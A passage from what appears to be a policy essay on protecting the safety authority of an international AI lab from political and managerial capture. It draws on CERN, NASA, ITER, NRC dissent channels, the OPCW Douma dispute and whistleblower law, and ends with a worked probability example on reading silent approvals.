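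The authority should therefore record that the model failed the standard, and the council should separately record its decision to go ahead and its reasons. If the authority were instead persuaded that a rival's advance makes the model safe enough, its approval would be captured assent. With an honest override, engineers also know which safeguards are missing, and reviewers can still judge the next model by the original standard, whereas NASA's managers stopped holding the O-rings to theirs.

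A formal override might make it respectable to ignore the authority, particularly after the second or third use. But governments that all want a model will find some way to get it, and without a lawful route they would have more reason to pressure the reviewers. Even with an override available, ministers may prefer a quiet clearance to an override with their names on it. The council should have to identify the model, the missing safeguards and the evidence about the rival, and the override should cover only that model. Members would also need someone to question the evidence, since the intelligence services reporting on the rival would belong to the governments that wanted to hurry.

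### What still works when everyone agrees?

Fixing thresholds in advance helps because governments write them before they know whose model will fail. But the thresholds can still be too loose if members write them at a bad time. ICCAT's 2006 plan fixed its catch limits years ahead, at nearly twice the recommended level. And if the council can change a threshold by an ordinary vote, it will do so in a scare when nearly every member wants the change.

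A waiting period gives the scare time to pass. The rules could require the council to vote for an override twice, two weeks apart. If half of all scares faded between the votes, the chance of at least five members of the invented lab pressing for an override would fall from 24% with one vote to about 12% with two. The authority could use the time to finish its tests or check reports of the rival's progress. The wait has to be short because, if the rival's advance is real, members will lose some of the lead they wanted to protect.

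Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar for drugs, a "holding tank" in which some drugs approved during a rush would get a second review before final approval. A lab could let staff use a model internally under tight restrictions, then review it again before any wider deployment. This would work for reversible decisions. A second review would be no use after the weights were released, which is a good reason not to allow overrides for such releases.

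Published reasons work more slowly. The tuna commission's critics could compare the advice with the quota every year, but the members still took three years to lower the quota to the recommended range. Publication may do more when the decision-makers care about their reputation for expertise. The recent review of FDA research found that the agency's decisions usually matched its advisory committees' recommendations, and that the agency was usually more cautious when they differed. But the agency and the committees may agree mainly because they read the same evidence. A secretive AI lab could publish the vote and the part of the standard that the model failed without explaining how the model works, though members would object that even this reveals something to the rival.

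The strongest protection is to require a treaty amendment to loosen the standard, so that even a unanimous council couldn't loosen it alone. Amendments usually also need domestic approval, which involves parliaments and gives the public time to notice. The drawback is that AI changes much faster than treaties do. The lab could reduce this problem by requiring an amendment only for loosening the standard and letting the council tighten it by ordinary vote. An excessively strict standard would then be hard to correct, and members with close rivals would object strongly.

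Members might also get around the treaty without amending it. An act of Congress established the NRC's advisory committee, yet the agency could narrow what the committee reviews with a rule of its own. The treaty would therefore have to establish the authority and also define which models it reviews and what counts as passing. Even then, governments can ignore what they have signed. ICCAT (2007) acknowledged that the previous year's tuna measures had not been "fully implemented". When every member benefits from a breach, none will report it, so someone outside the council would also need the right to complain.

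## To whom should the safety authority report?

Whoever hires the safety authority's head, pays its staff and judges their work may be able to influence what they find, even if a treaty settles which models the authority reviews and what counts as passing.

The authority's reporting line is the chain of people who hold power over its staff and work. Organisation charts usually show this line as a single arrow, but it includes several powers. Whoever appoints the head can choose someone with convenient views. Whoever sets pay can tie bonuses to the lab's output, and whoever controls promotion decides a reviewer's prospects after an unpopular stop. A manager who sets the work plan can keep reviewers busy with minor models while a risky one goes ahead. Whoever controls access to the council decides whether members hear the authority's reasons directly or in the director's summary. Dismissal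 is the most visible power and perhaps the least necessary, because the others can quietly achieve the same result.

Internal auditors have a similar problem, since they check the managers who employ them. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, the chief auditor normally reports functionally to the board, which approves the audit plan and budget and has the final say on the chief auditor's appointment, pay and removal. The chief auditor also reports administratively, usually to the chief executive, who handles everyday matters such as expenses and office space.

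This split would suit a safety authority, provided that nobody treats an important power as administrative. Reviewers need enough computing time to run their own tests, for example, but an administrator might see it as a routine resource like office space.

A split reporting line can also leave the top manager in charge. In *CERN management structure for 2026–2030, part 3*, Mark Thomson, CERN's director-general, explains that the internal audit service sits in the Site Operations sector for administrative purposes but reports directly to him. This protects the auditors from the head of that sector, but not from Thomson.

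A joint AI lab could choose among four basic designs, each with a weak point on both routes to capture.

| The authority reports to | Weak point against member states | Weak point against management |
|---|---|---|
| The director | A government can press the director, who needs its money | The director can overrule reviewers or decide their careers |
| The council | Governments can threaten the head's job or trade votes | Members may know only what the director tells them |
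| A separate expert board | Governments can fill the board with sympathetic experts | The board depends on the lab's staff for evidence |
| A regulator outside the lab | The regulator's own government can influence it | The lab knows its models better and can delay bad news |

### CERN's safety department

CERN uses the first design. Its director-general is ultimately responsible for safety, according to Delille (2022), who has led the safety staff since 2021. The safety staff write the safety rules, monitor radiation and authorise projects with major safety implications.

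CERN's *Occupational Health & Safety and Environmental Protection Unit (HSE), 2010-Present* describes safety clearances as granted "on behalf of the Director-General", although granting them sounds like the work of a safety authority. Cennini (2012) explained in *Adverse Event Management from the HSE perspective* that the head of safety could also refer a clearance decision to the director-general. Referring a decision is reasonable when an expert is unsure, but it also lets an expert under pressure avoid refusing.

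In the structure for 2026 to 2030, the safety unit became a department. Thomson nominated Delille to lead it, and the council approved the choice, as it did for the other department heads. Council approval makes it harder to appoint an obviously unsuitable person, but the director-general still supervises the department.

The design has advantages. A head of safety with direct access to the director can get a dangerous machine switched off quickly, and no one can claim that safety is somebody else's job. CERN's record on radiation is also very good. In 2024, its neighbours received less than a hundredth of the legal limit, according to CERN's *Ionising Radiation*. But physicists understand radiation well, and CERN's director gains little from exposing the neighbours to more of it. The director of an AI lab would have a much stronger interest in what the safety authority concluded, and the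 World Bank case suggests that member states who disliked its conclusions would press the director to change them.

### NASA's second chain of command

NASA tried to make its reviewers independent of project managers while keeping them inside the agency. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on any waivers. Under that arrangement, a project manager like Lawrence Mulloy could no longer waive his own launch constraint. In the system NASA eventually adopted, engineering, safety and medical specialists work alongside each programme but answer to a separate chain of command, and their funding doesn't depend on the programme. If a specialist and a programme manager disagree, they can take the question up both chains, as far as the administrator.

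In 2003 NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center with its own budget for tests and analyses, so that a programme would no longer supply all the evidence about itself.

The new system faced a test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Helium leaked, and several thrusters failed as the capsule approached. Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the astronauts home safely, but NASA's engineers could not rule out further thruster failures. In August the agency decided to send the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. NASA had required evidence of safety before it would go ahead, which was close to the reverse of its approach the night before Challenger's launch.

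NASA's investigation report, released in February 2026, was much less flattering. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, the administrator, said the failures of leadership and decision-making troubled him more than the hardware. Thrusters had also failed on earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA had flown again without establishing the root cause. Some staff told investigators about shouting in meetings and about managers who disregarded views that did not fit the outcome they wanted.

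The reforms may well have helped NASA make a cautious decision in August, though one flight can't prove it. Caution was also easier than usual because SpaceX offered another way home. The reforms did not prevent a launch with unexplained faults or make disagreement comfortable. An engineer whose salary is separate from the programme has less to fear from its manager, but the manager can still ignore the engineer.

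Both of NASA's reporting chains also end with the same person. In an AI lab, this design would protect reviewers from the manager of one training run, but not from a director who had promised the model to the council.

### Reporting to the council

The council could itself appoint the head of the authority. This would remove the director's most obvious means of pressure and give reviewers the independent superior that the *Doing Business* team lacked.

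But the OPCW's José Bustani already answered to governments, and they dismissed him. A council would also be a distant employer. Its national delegates might meet a few times a year but speak to the lab's director every week, so they would often hear the director's account of a disputed test first.

The head of the authority would need the right to call a council meeting and address it without the director present. Delegates would also have to avoid managing the authority's work plan. If any member could demand a review of any project, a government could keep a rival's model under examination for months without voting to stop it.

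### A board of experts with legal power

A board of experts could stand between the authority and the governments. CFG proposes two independent expert boards, but they would only give guidance. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that Congress give the project's board binding authority over whether large models go ahead, but her plan is for a project that the US government runs alone.

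Technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. They would do this before and after the main training run, before any use inside the project, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed, so inconclusive evidence would stop the work.

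Hastings-Woodhouse would model appointments on those to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. The board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy must answer but may reject. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar appointment process but makes binding rules. Its recent push for faster licensing suggests that neither legal power nor Senate confirmation keeps a board independent of the government's priorities.

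A joint lab would need a treaty in place of an act of Congress, and could replace the limit on members from the same party with a limit of one member per country. If the board had five members and a two-thirds voting rule, four would have to approve a model, so any two could block it. A government with two reliable allies on the board could therefore block a rival's project, but it would need four to get its own approved.

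The definition of an expert could matter as much as the voting rule. Hastings-Woodhouse wants members who understand catastrophic risks from AI, and warns against choosing people just for publishing widely on machine learning. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about such risks, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how respondents saw the danger. The qualifications for membership could therefore determine much of how strict the board is. A government that wanted faster approvals could make the reasonable-sounding proposal that every member have experience building large models.

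The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors on site. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the only estimate doesn't come from the people who want to proceed. These are good protections against capture by management, although the teams building the model would still write the safety case.

Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to the government. She admits that the boundary is blurred, since fear of a rival could affect how much risk board members tolerate. Her plan also allows the president to halt training immediately. In a joint lab, giving the leader of every member state the same power would make it very easy to halt training without good reason.

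### What France and Switzerland can do at CERN

The last option is a regulator outside the lab. CERN has two for radiation safety, because its site crosses the border between France and Switzerland. For years the French and Swiss parts of the site followed different rules, even though they formed a single installation. The two governments and CERN agreed on a common system in November 2010.

Under the draft that CERN (2010) put to its council, CERN writes its own rules, and the French and Swiss authorities certify that the rules protect people as well as national law would. The authorities also approve CERN's methods for estimating radiation exposure. They visit the site on agreed dates, and CERN must respond to their observations. They also place their own radiation monitors on the site, so they have some evidence that doesn't come from CERN.

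Under the agreement, either government may act to protect its own security, including by asking CERN to suspend operations, but the authorities are not expressly empowered to order a shutdown. Disputes about the agreement go first to the president of CERN's council, who can try to settle them or pass them to the council, and then to an arbitrator. The official text, *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2011), also requires three years' notice from any party that wants to leave, so neither host can threaten to withdraw immediately over one experiment.

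This system depends on cooperation. It seems to work well at CERN, but an AI lab director determined to continue could treat a request to stop as the start of a negotiation.

### The regulator that stopped ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has a regulator that can refuse it permission. ITER's seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. International organisations are usually immune from many national laws, but ITER's founding agreement requires it to follow French nuclear safety law.

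France authorised the installation in 2012. A year later its nuclear safety regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), set "hold points", construction steps that ITER may not begin without permission. In February 2021 ITER applied to start assembling the tokamak, the machine that will contain the fusion reaction. ASN (2022) refused in a letter dated 25 January, a week before its deadline, and gave detailed reasons:

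- ITER expected more neutron radiation than the maximum allowed for in the design.
- Its radiation maps did not show that it could keep workers' exposure under control.
- The shielding design was unfinished, and its weight would affect the structure supporting the machine.
- The structural calculations left out recent changes in weight, and the fact that the concrete slab had come away from some of its earthquake bearings.
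- The first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the chamber around the fusion reaction, had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welds might not work.

ASN recommended a thorough design review, with contributions from outsiders, before ITER applied again. It also urged ITER not to do anything to the faulty sections that would be hard to reverse.

ITER's management gave a much calmer account. Its head of safety and quality, Gilles Perrier, wrote in *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022) that ASN had "requested some further clarifications". He described the faults in the vessel as limited and said that ITER hoped to provide key answers within months without delaying the schedule. Members who heard only this version could easily have missed how much was wrong. An AI lab's safety authority should therefore send its own written reasons to the council.

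ITER lowered the first section into the assembly pit in May 2022, then discovered corrosion in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, and took the section out again in 2023 for repairs. In its report for 2022, ASN criticised a "lack of safety culture" in how ITER handled some manufacturing defects, and stressed the need for prompt and complete information.

*Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) reports that workers repaired the vessel sections by rebuilding their edges with added metal and machining them to the right shape, and that they replaced the corroded pipes. Assembly work restarted in September 2024. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, counts renewed trust with the regulator among the project's main reforms, and ASN also reported greater openness in 2024.

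This is good evidence that ASN was right about the vessel. In early 2022, Perrier expected adjustments to the robotic welding procedure to deal with the faults, but ITER ended up rebuilding the edges. The delay caused by the refusal is harder to estimate, because the corrosion would have forced ITER to stop for repairs anyway, and ITER found the leaking pipes in its own inspection.

The restriction has remained in force since the repairs ended. ASNR, as the regulator is now called, stated in its report for 2025 that ITER still needed permission to assemble the vessel. Meanwhile, ITER continues to place sections in the pit because it regards welding them together as the irreversible step. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that ITER installed the sixth of nine sections in July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule.

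This is a sensible way to avoid idle time, but each section placed in the pit would make a refusal more expensive. An AI lab could create the same pressure by building a data centre and promising member states a model before asking permission to train it. Its safety authority should rule on the plan before the lab spends most of the money.

### Could the regulator itself give way?

In April 2026, ITER (2026) announced that ASNR had agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment. Barabaschi had made this a priority soon after taking office in 2022, and ITER's council expected the exemption to help with the schedule and costs. Such a decision might make an outsider suspect capture.

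The technical argument for the exemption is strong, however. The rules came from fission reactors, where pressure is the main load, whereas electromagnetic forces determine the design of ITER's vessel. The vessel remains under nuclear safety supervision. Britain regulates fusion machines like other non-nuclear uses of radioactive material, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026), so the French position is hardly lax by comparison. Still, ITER must now propose new technical criteria for its own vessel, and ASNR must judge them with few similar machines to refer to. An AI regulator would often be in this position, probably with less expertise in AI than ASNR has in nuclear engineering.

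The choice of host country may be a bigger problem. Other members pay for ITER, but a French agency decides whether assembly can proceed, and French politicians can reorganise that agency. In 2025 they merged the agency, then called ASN, with the institute that had provided its technical advice, and renamed it ASNR. Nothing suggests that France did this because of ITER, or that it has used the regulator against another member. France benefits from hosting the reactor and has little reason to obstruct it.

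The host of an AI lab might have a national AI company that competes with the lab, and its regulator could stop the lab's models on safety grounds to help that company. Or the host might value the lab's jobs and prestige so much that its regulator felt pressure to approve everything. The members could choose a host without a leading AI company, but that host might lack the expertise to regulate the lab. They could also have two regulators, as CERN does, and give both ASNR's power to refuse. If either regulator could stop a model, one host could obstruct a rival on its own, but if both had to agree, one host could protect a dangerous project by withholding its consent.

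## Do formal dissent channels work?

An independent reporting line protects reviewers from people outside the safety authority. It does little for a reviewer whose own superiors decide to clear a model the reviewer thinks is dangerous. Some organisations give such staff a dissent channel, a formal procedure for recording a disagreement and getting an answer.

*Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a report for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, divides the dissent channels in American government agencies into two types. Reporting mechanisms make sure leaders hear about a disagreement, while resolution mechanisms investigate it and reach a conclusion. An AI lab would also have to decide whether to delay the disputed action until there is a conclusion, since a conclusion is useless if it comes after the lab has published the model's weights.

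| Channel | Who answers the objection | Does the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|
| State Department's Dissent Channel | The secretary of state's policy planning staff | No |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinion programme | The head of the responsible office, after a panel reports | No |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence process | A manager above the official who signs the document | Normally yes |

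### Two ways to object at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its non-concurrence process in 2006 for decisions still in draft. Under the NRC's (2020) rules, an employee who wrote, contributed to or had to review a document can refuse to approve it. The employee should first try to settle the matter informally, then fill in a form giving reasons and alternatives. The employee can also ask for a written answer. The employee's supervisor must read the form. A coordinator and the employee then agree on a summary of the issues, and the coordinator works out a response under a manager who normally ranks above the official due to sign the document.

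The file, including the objection, then goes back to everyone who had to approve the draft, and those who already approved it can change their minds. The official normally can't sign until the review is complete, but in rare cases may sign earlier after consulting the director of the enforcement office, which runs the process.

Managers can reject the employee's objection and issue the document anyway, but they have to consider it first, and colleagues who approved the draft without knowing about the problem can reconsider. If the document goes up to the agency's executive director or its commissioners, the form must go with it. A rule like this might have helped Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle manager who never heard about Thiokol's objection to launching Challenger.

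The Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme is older, dating from the year after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and covers positions that the agency has already adopted. The NRC (2023) describes the steps:

1. An employee or contractor explains the disagreement in writing and can suggest people to review it.
2. A programme manager checks whether the case qualifies, and may try to settle it informally.
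3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from the dissenter's list. The chair can't be the dissenter's supervisor or that supervisor's boss.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the dissenter, investigates, and aims to report within 75 business days.
5. The head of the office that produced the disputed position, or a deputy, aims to decide within another 30 business days.
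6. An employee can appeal, usually to the executive director. A contractor can't.

The 2023 rules set goals of 135 business days for the whole process and 77 for an appeal, almost ten months in total. The disputed position is not automatically suspended in the meantime.

The fifth step is the weakest because the official who decides isn't bound by the panel's conclusions and runs the office whose work is in dispute. In one case, the NRC had allowed a nuclear plant to keep running for 21 days with a broken backup generator. The plant owner's risk assessment assumed that no other safety equipment would fail or be unavailable during that time. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the DPO panel found this assumption inconsistent with the agency's own guidance, but the office director still had the authority to decide.

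### How many cases change anything?

Staff rarely use either channel. From 2014 to August 2018 they filed 67 non-concurrences and 23 DPOs, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), while the agency made thousands of decisions a year. By 2026 the two channels together handled about ten cases a year or fewer, down from 27 in 2017.

The decline could mean that managers now settle disagreements earlier, or that staff have given up. The NRC's own review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), warns that the number of cases can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and so doesn't measure effectiveness.

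The share of cases that changed a decision would be a more useful measure, but the NRC's tracking data offered little evidence of quality. Harrison found that the data confirmed complaints about delay but could not be used to check other complaints, such as those about independence or the quality of reviews. Managers and staff Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the channels even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. A formal hearing is a decent way to treat employees, but an AI lab would need its channel to catch mistakes.

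Some dissents have clearly made a difference. In 2019 an employee's dissent about nuclear fuel led the NRC to clarify its policies, after the employee appealed an initial rejection. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach consider such changes fairly common at the NRC, though they found few public success stories across the six agencies they studied.

Former dissenters were also fairly positive when the NRC (2014) surveyed the 12 DPO submitters who still worked there. Of the nine who replied, eight said they had been understood and treated fairly, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the survey left out submitters who had quit, who are the most likely to have had a bad experience.

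### Fear of retaliation

In a survey of people who had used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence process, three quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought managers had fully considered their views, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Few people use the process, so each percentage may represent only a handful of employees.

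Employees who perceive retaliation may be mistaken, since a poor review can have other causes. The NRC's internal study of reprisal, released in another *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), describes a 2010 audit in which the agency's inspector general confirmed that several employees received lower ratings soon after filing a non-concurrence, but couldn't establish that the filing was the cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* notes that every DPO submitter who answered a later survey reported negative consequences. The NRC withheld the number of respondents to protect their identities, and there may have been only one.

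Surveys of the whole workforce are more reliable. In 2015, about 62% of employees said they were willing to use the channels and about 15% said they were not. Of those unwilling, 82% feared negative consequences, or roughly one in eight of all employees. About a third of all staff thought using the channels harmed a career, and about half didn't know. A safety authority with 80 reviewers and similar attitudes would have about ten too afraid to use the channel, and one of them might be the only person who understood a particular test.

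### Answers in weeks instead of months

Most differing professional opinion cases at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, which would be far too slow for an AI lab. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended faster handling, ways to settle cases without escalating them, and responses proportionate to each issue's safety significance.

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted much shorter targets for resolving staff dissent. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) connects the change to the law and executive order that have sped up reactor licensing. Non-concurrences, which used to take 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15, and differing professional opinions (DPOs) should take 11 to 21. Staff who handle a case will work on nothing else until it is finished. Two trial non-concurrences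 took an average of 7.5 business days.

Given these targets, a lab might be able to suspend a decision while it considers an objection without losing months. But two trials are not much evidence, and a fast answer can still be wrong. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach cite a 2018 survey in which most dissenters cared more about the channels' effectiveness than their efficiency.

The NRC will also rank each objection by safety significance and avoid spending resources on issues it has already addressed. This is sensible for trivial disputes but could go badly wrong where an organisation has become used to a danger. By 1985 NASA had formally accepted burned O-rings many times, so another complaint about them might have looked minor and repetitive. The NRC's 2023 rules at least let staff reopen an old issue if they had significant new information. An AI lab would need that exception, and someone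 other than the manager being challenged should decide whether it applies.

### Dissent at the State Department and the EPA

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, partly to reduce leaks. American diplomats and other direct employees can write straight to the secretary of state's policy planning staff and should generally receive a reply within 60 days, which they can't appeal. Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, they have used the channel only five to ten times a year.

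The duty to reply doesn't guarantee a serious answer. Several former employees told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that replies may simply repeat existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, didn't recall getting a formal reply. He later heard informally that his argument had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks."

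Promotion rules add to the fear of retaliation, because diplomats who aren't promoted within a set time have to leave. A supervisor could therefore damage a dissenter's career with a lukewarm assessment that would be hard to challenge. Reviewers on short contracts at an AI lab would be similarly vulnerable.

Dissenters who go public can face much more open punishment. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employees signed a public declaration of dissent against the agency's leadership, many anonymously. Within days the EPA put about 140 signatories on leave, and later dismissed some of them. It said it would not tolerate career staff undermining the administration's agenda.

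The EPA case shows how quickly leaders can act against dissenters, even while the legality of their actions is in dispute. It does not test an internal channel, because the signatories published a broad political criticism instead of asking a panel to settle a technical dispute. An internal rule against retaliation may not protect dissenters much better if the same leaders enforce it. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that, according to the federal office that protects whistleblowers, it was "untested" whether American whistleblower law covered the use of a dissent channel.

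### The Douma inspectors

The dispute over Douma, a Syrian town near Damascus, shows how a technical disagreement can become part of a conflict between governments. Dozens of people died there on 7 April 2018 in what appeared to be a chemical attack. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syrian targets a week later. Syria and its ally Russia said the attack was staged. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but they had no mandate to assign blame.

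In June 2018 one inspector complained that a shortened draft of the interim report overstated the evidence for chlorine and left out doubts about whether the victims' symptoms matched chlorine exposure. The interim report published in July was more cautious than that draft. But in March 2019 the final report found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas.

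Another inspector, Ian Henderson, had studied two gas cylinders at the scene. He concluded that they had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would have been evidence against the Syrian air force's involvement. The final report didn't include his assessment, which leaked in May 2019.

The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leak. In February 2020 he announced that both inspectors had breached confidentiality. He said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Arias stood by the final report. He said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and the other inspector had left before most of the analysis was done.

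Later findings contradicted Henderson. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, assigned to identify those responsible, found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team identified. The team had also considered whether the attack was staged and found that the evidence was against it.

Henderson therefore seems to have been wrong about the cylinders, but the first complaint may have led to a more careful interim report. Russia found the dispute useful whether or not the complaints had merit, and in January 2020 it arranged a meeting of Security Council members at which Henderson spoke by video. This doesn't show that he was working for Russia, because a government can also make use of a sincere objection.

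An inquiry into a leak could not show whether the OPCW had examined the inspectors' objections fairly, although Arias had good reason to protect confidential information. His remarks about the inspectors' roles did not address their technical arguments. The NRC tells its panels to ignore a dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. If an independent panel had given Henderson a detailed answer before the final report appeared, Russia could still have publicised his assessment, but the OPCW could have published the reasons for rejecting it.

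An AI lab could face a similar dispute if a reviewer from country B objected to clearing country A's model and B's government backed the objection. The panel should judge the objection on the evidence, whoever benefits. If B's government had instructed the reviewer to object, that would call for a separate investigation, but it wouldn't invalidate a bad test result.

### What protects an international official?

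Staff of international organisations usually have immunity from national courts for what they say and do in their official work. This would stop a government from suing or prosecuting a reviewer over an unwelcome finding. But the immunity exists for the organisation's benefit, and the organisation can waive it.

The organisation usually has immunity too, so a reviewer it dismissed generally couldn't sue it in an ordinary court. They would have to go through the lab's internal appeals and then an administrative tribunal, which wouldn't decide whether a model was safe. Such a tribunal ruled for José Bustani, but too late to keep him at the OPCW.

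Neither immunity nor a tribunal can protect a reviewer's career at home. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years' service, so many inspectors must expect to look for work at home afterwards, perhaps with the government or an institute that depends on it. A government doesn't need to threaten an official who already expects to depend on it for their next job. Longer contracts would help, as would several years of guaranteed pay for a reviewer who couldn't safely go home.

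AI whistleblower laws might protect some people who work with the lab. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It forbids them to punish employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. An engineer from another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on more general laws. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the whistleblower monthly updates.

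From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as current employees, and normally requires a response to a report within three months. But it mainly protects people who report breaches of law, so a reviewer who objected to a reckless but lawful decision might not be protected.

If an American company built models for the lab under contract, its employees in California could use the state's whistleblower law. The lab's own officials probably couldn't rely on that law or the EU's unless the founding treaty allowed it. Even then, reporting to California's attorney general or an EU authority would give one member sensitive information about a shared project. That member could use a genuine warning to campaign against a rival's model. The treaty should therefore name an outside body, not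 controlled by any single member, to receive reports.

### A surrogate for the dissenter

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving a US government AI project a dissent channel that would have to resolve disputes instead of just recording them. Contractors could use it, and dissenters could appeal. Its panel might come from the project's internal audit team, and a surrogate could represent the dissenter to keep their identity secret. She also wants stronger legal protection for people who reasonably believe that a disclosure would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because a "substantial and specific danger" from AI may be very hard to prove in advance.

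The surrogate idea comes from the NRC, where an employee can give an unsigned DPO to a manager or the programme manager, who passes messages between the employee and the panel. The NRC doesn't accept completely anonymous DPOs. With a surrogate, the panel can ask the employee questions, which matters in a technical dispute. But the NRC warns that it may not always be able to protect the employee's identity.

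A dissenter's identity would be harder to keep secret in an AI lab. If only three people ran a test, managers could easily guess who wrote a detailed objection to their interpretation of it. An NRC-style surrogate could file the objection in the name of the whole testing team, but the director might then punish the whole team. A surrogate who depended on the director for promotion, or expected to return to a member state's ministry, would also be a poor choice. A lawyer on a long contract with the authority might be safer, if neither the director nor any single government could end it.

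A surrogate also does nothing to suspend a decision. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that even junior technical staff should be able to halt a training run immediately, as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord. They would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. If their case was credible, it would go to the board within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

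She acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage, and suggests allowing staff only to request a pause if that risk seems too high. The risk would be greater in a joint lab, where a government might tell one of its nationals to stop a rival's run. The lab could let one person stop a run for an hour but require a reviewer from another country to agree to a longer halt. Delaying a release by a few days is usually less disruptive than interrupting a training run, so one reviewer's objection could suspend a release decision until a panel answered it. The NRC's trials suggest that the panel might need only a week or two, though the release should still wait if the panel missed its deadline.

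## Can the decision record show whether assent was genuine?

The files contain the same kind of signed form whether an honest safety authority approved good work or a captured one approved bad work.

Proving that assent was captured requires working out what the authority would have decided if it had faced no pressure and seen unfiltered information, and no file records that. Captured assent also isn't always a false clearance, because a reviewer may give in to pressure to approve a model that would have passed anyway.

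The council or its auditor can still look for patterns across many approvals. The easiest to spot is that nobody ever disagrees.

### How suspicious is silence?

Suppose the council thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has captured the authority, and it finds no dissent in the last 20 approvals. If a captured panel would record a dissent in only 2% of its approvals, the chance that it would record none in 20 approvals is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

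If an honest panel would record a dissent in 15% of its approvals, its chance of staying silent 20 times is 0.85²⁰, or about 3.9%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance of capture as

(0.2 × 0.67) / (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.039) ≈ 0.81.

The answer changes a great deal if honest reviewers seldom disagree.

| How often an honest panel records dissent | Its chance of 20 silent approvals | Chance of capture after 20 silent approvals |
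|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.9% | 81% |
| 8% | 19% | 47% |
| 3% | 54% | 23% |

In the bottom row, the silence barely raises the council's original suspicion. The council can learn from silence only if it knows how often honest reviewers disagree.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the approvals as independent. If several approvals concerned similar models, agreement on one would predict agreement on the next, and the lack of dissent would be weaker evidence of capture. A lab's record might also contain only five large approvals. Even with a normal dissent rate of 15%, five approvals without dissent would raise the chance of capture only to about 34%.

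The normal rate of dissent is hard to establish. At the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, the interest-rate committee had no dissenting votes in 2023 and two in 2024, according to the journalist Michael Derby. Kitco's *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026) reports that Jerome Powell chaired ten meetings before anyone dissented, while Kevin Warsh faced three dissents at his second meeting, in July 2026. Thomas McCabe chaired 19 meetings between 1948 and 1951 without a recorded dissent. A committee's dissent rate can evidently vary widely between chairs and years, so a run of meetings without dissent is by itself weak evidence about whether assent was genuine.

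The authority's past is a poor guide too, because the capture may have begun before the records did. Some reviewers stay silent because they fear for their careers, as at the American nuclear regulator, and this can happen even if nobody has captured the organisation.

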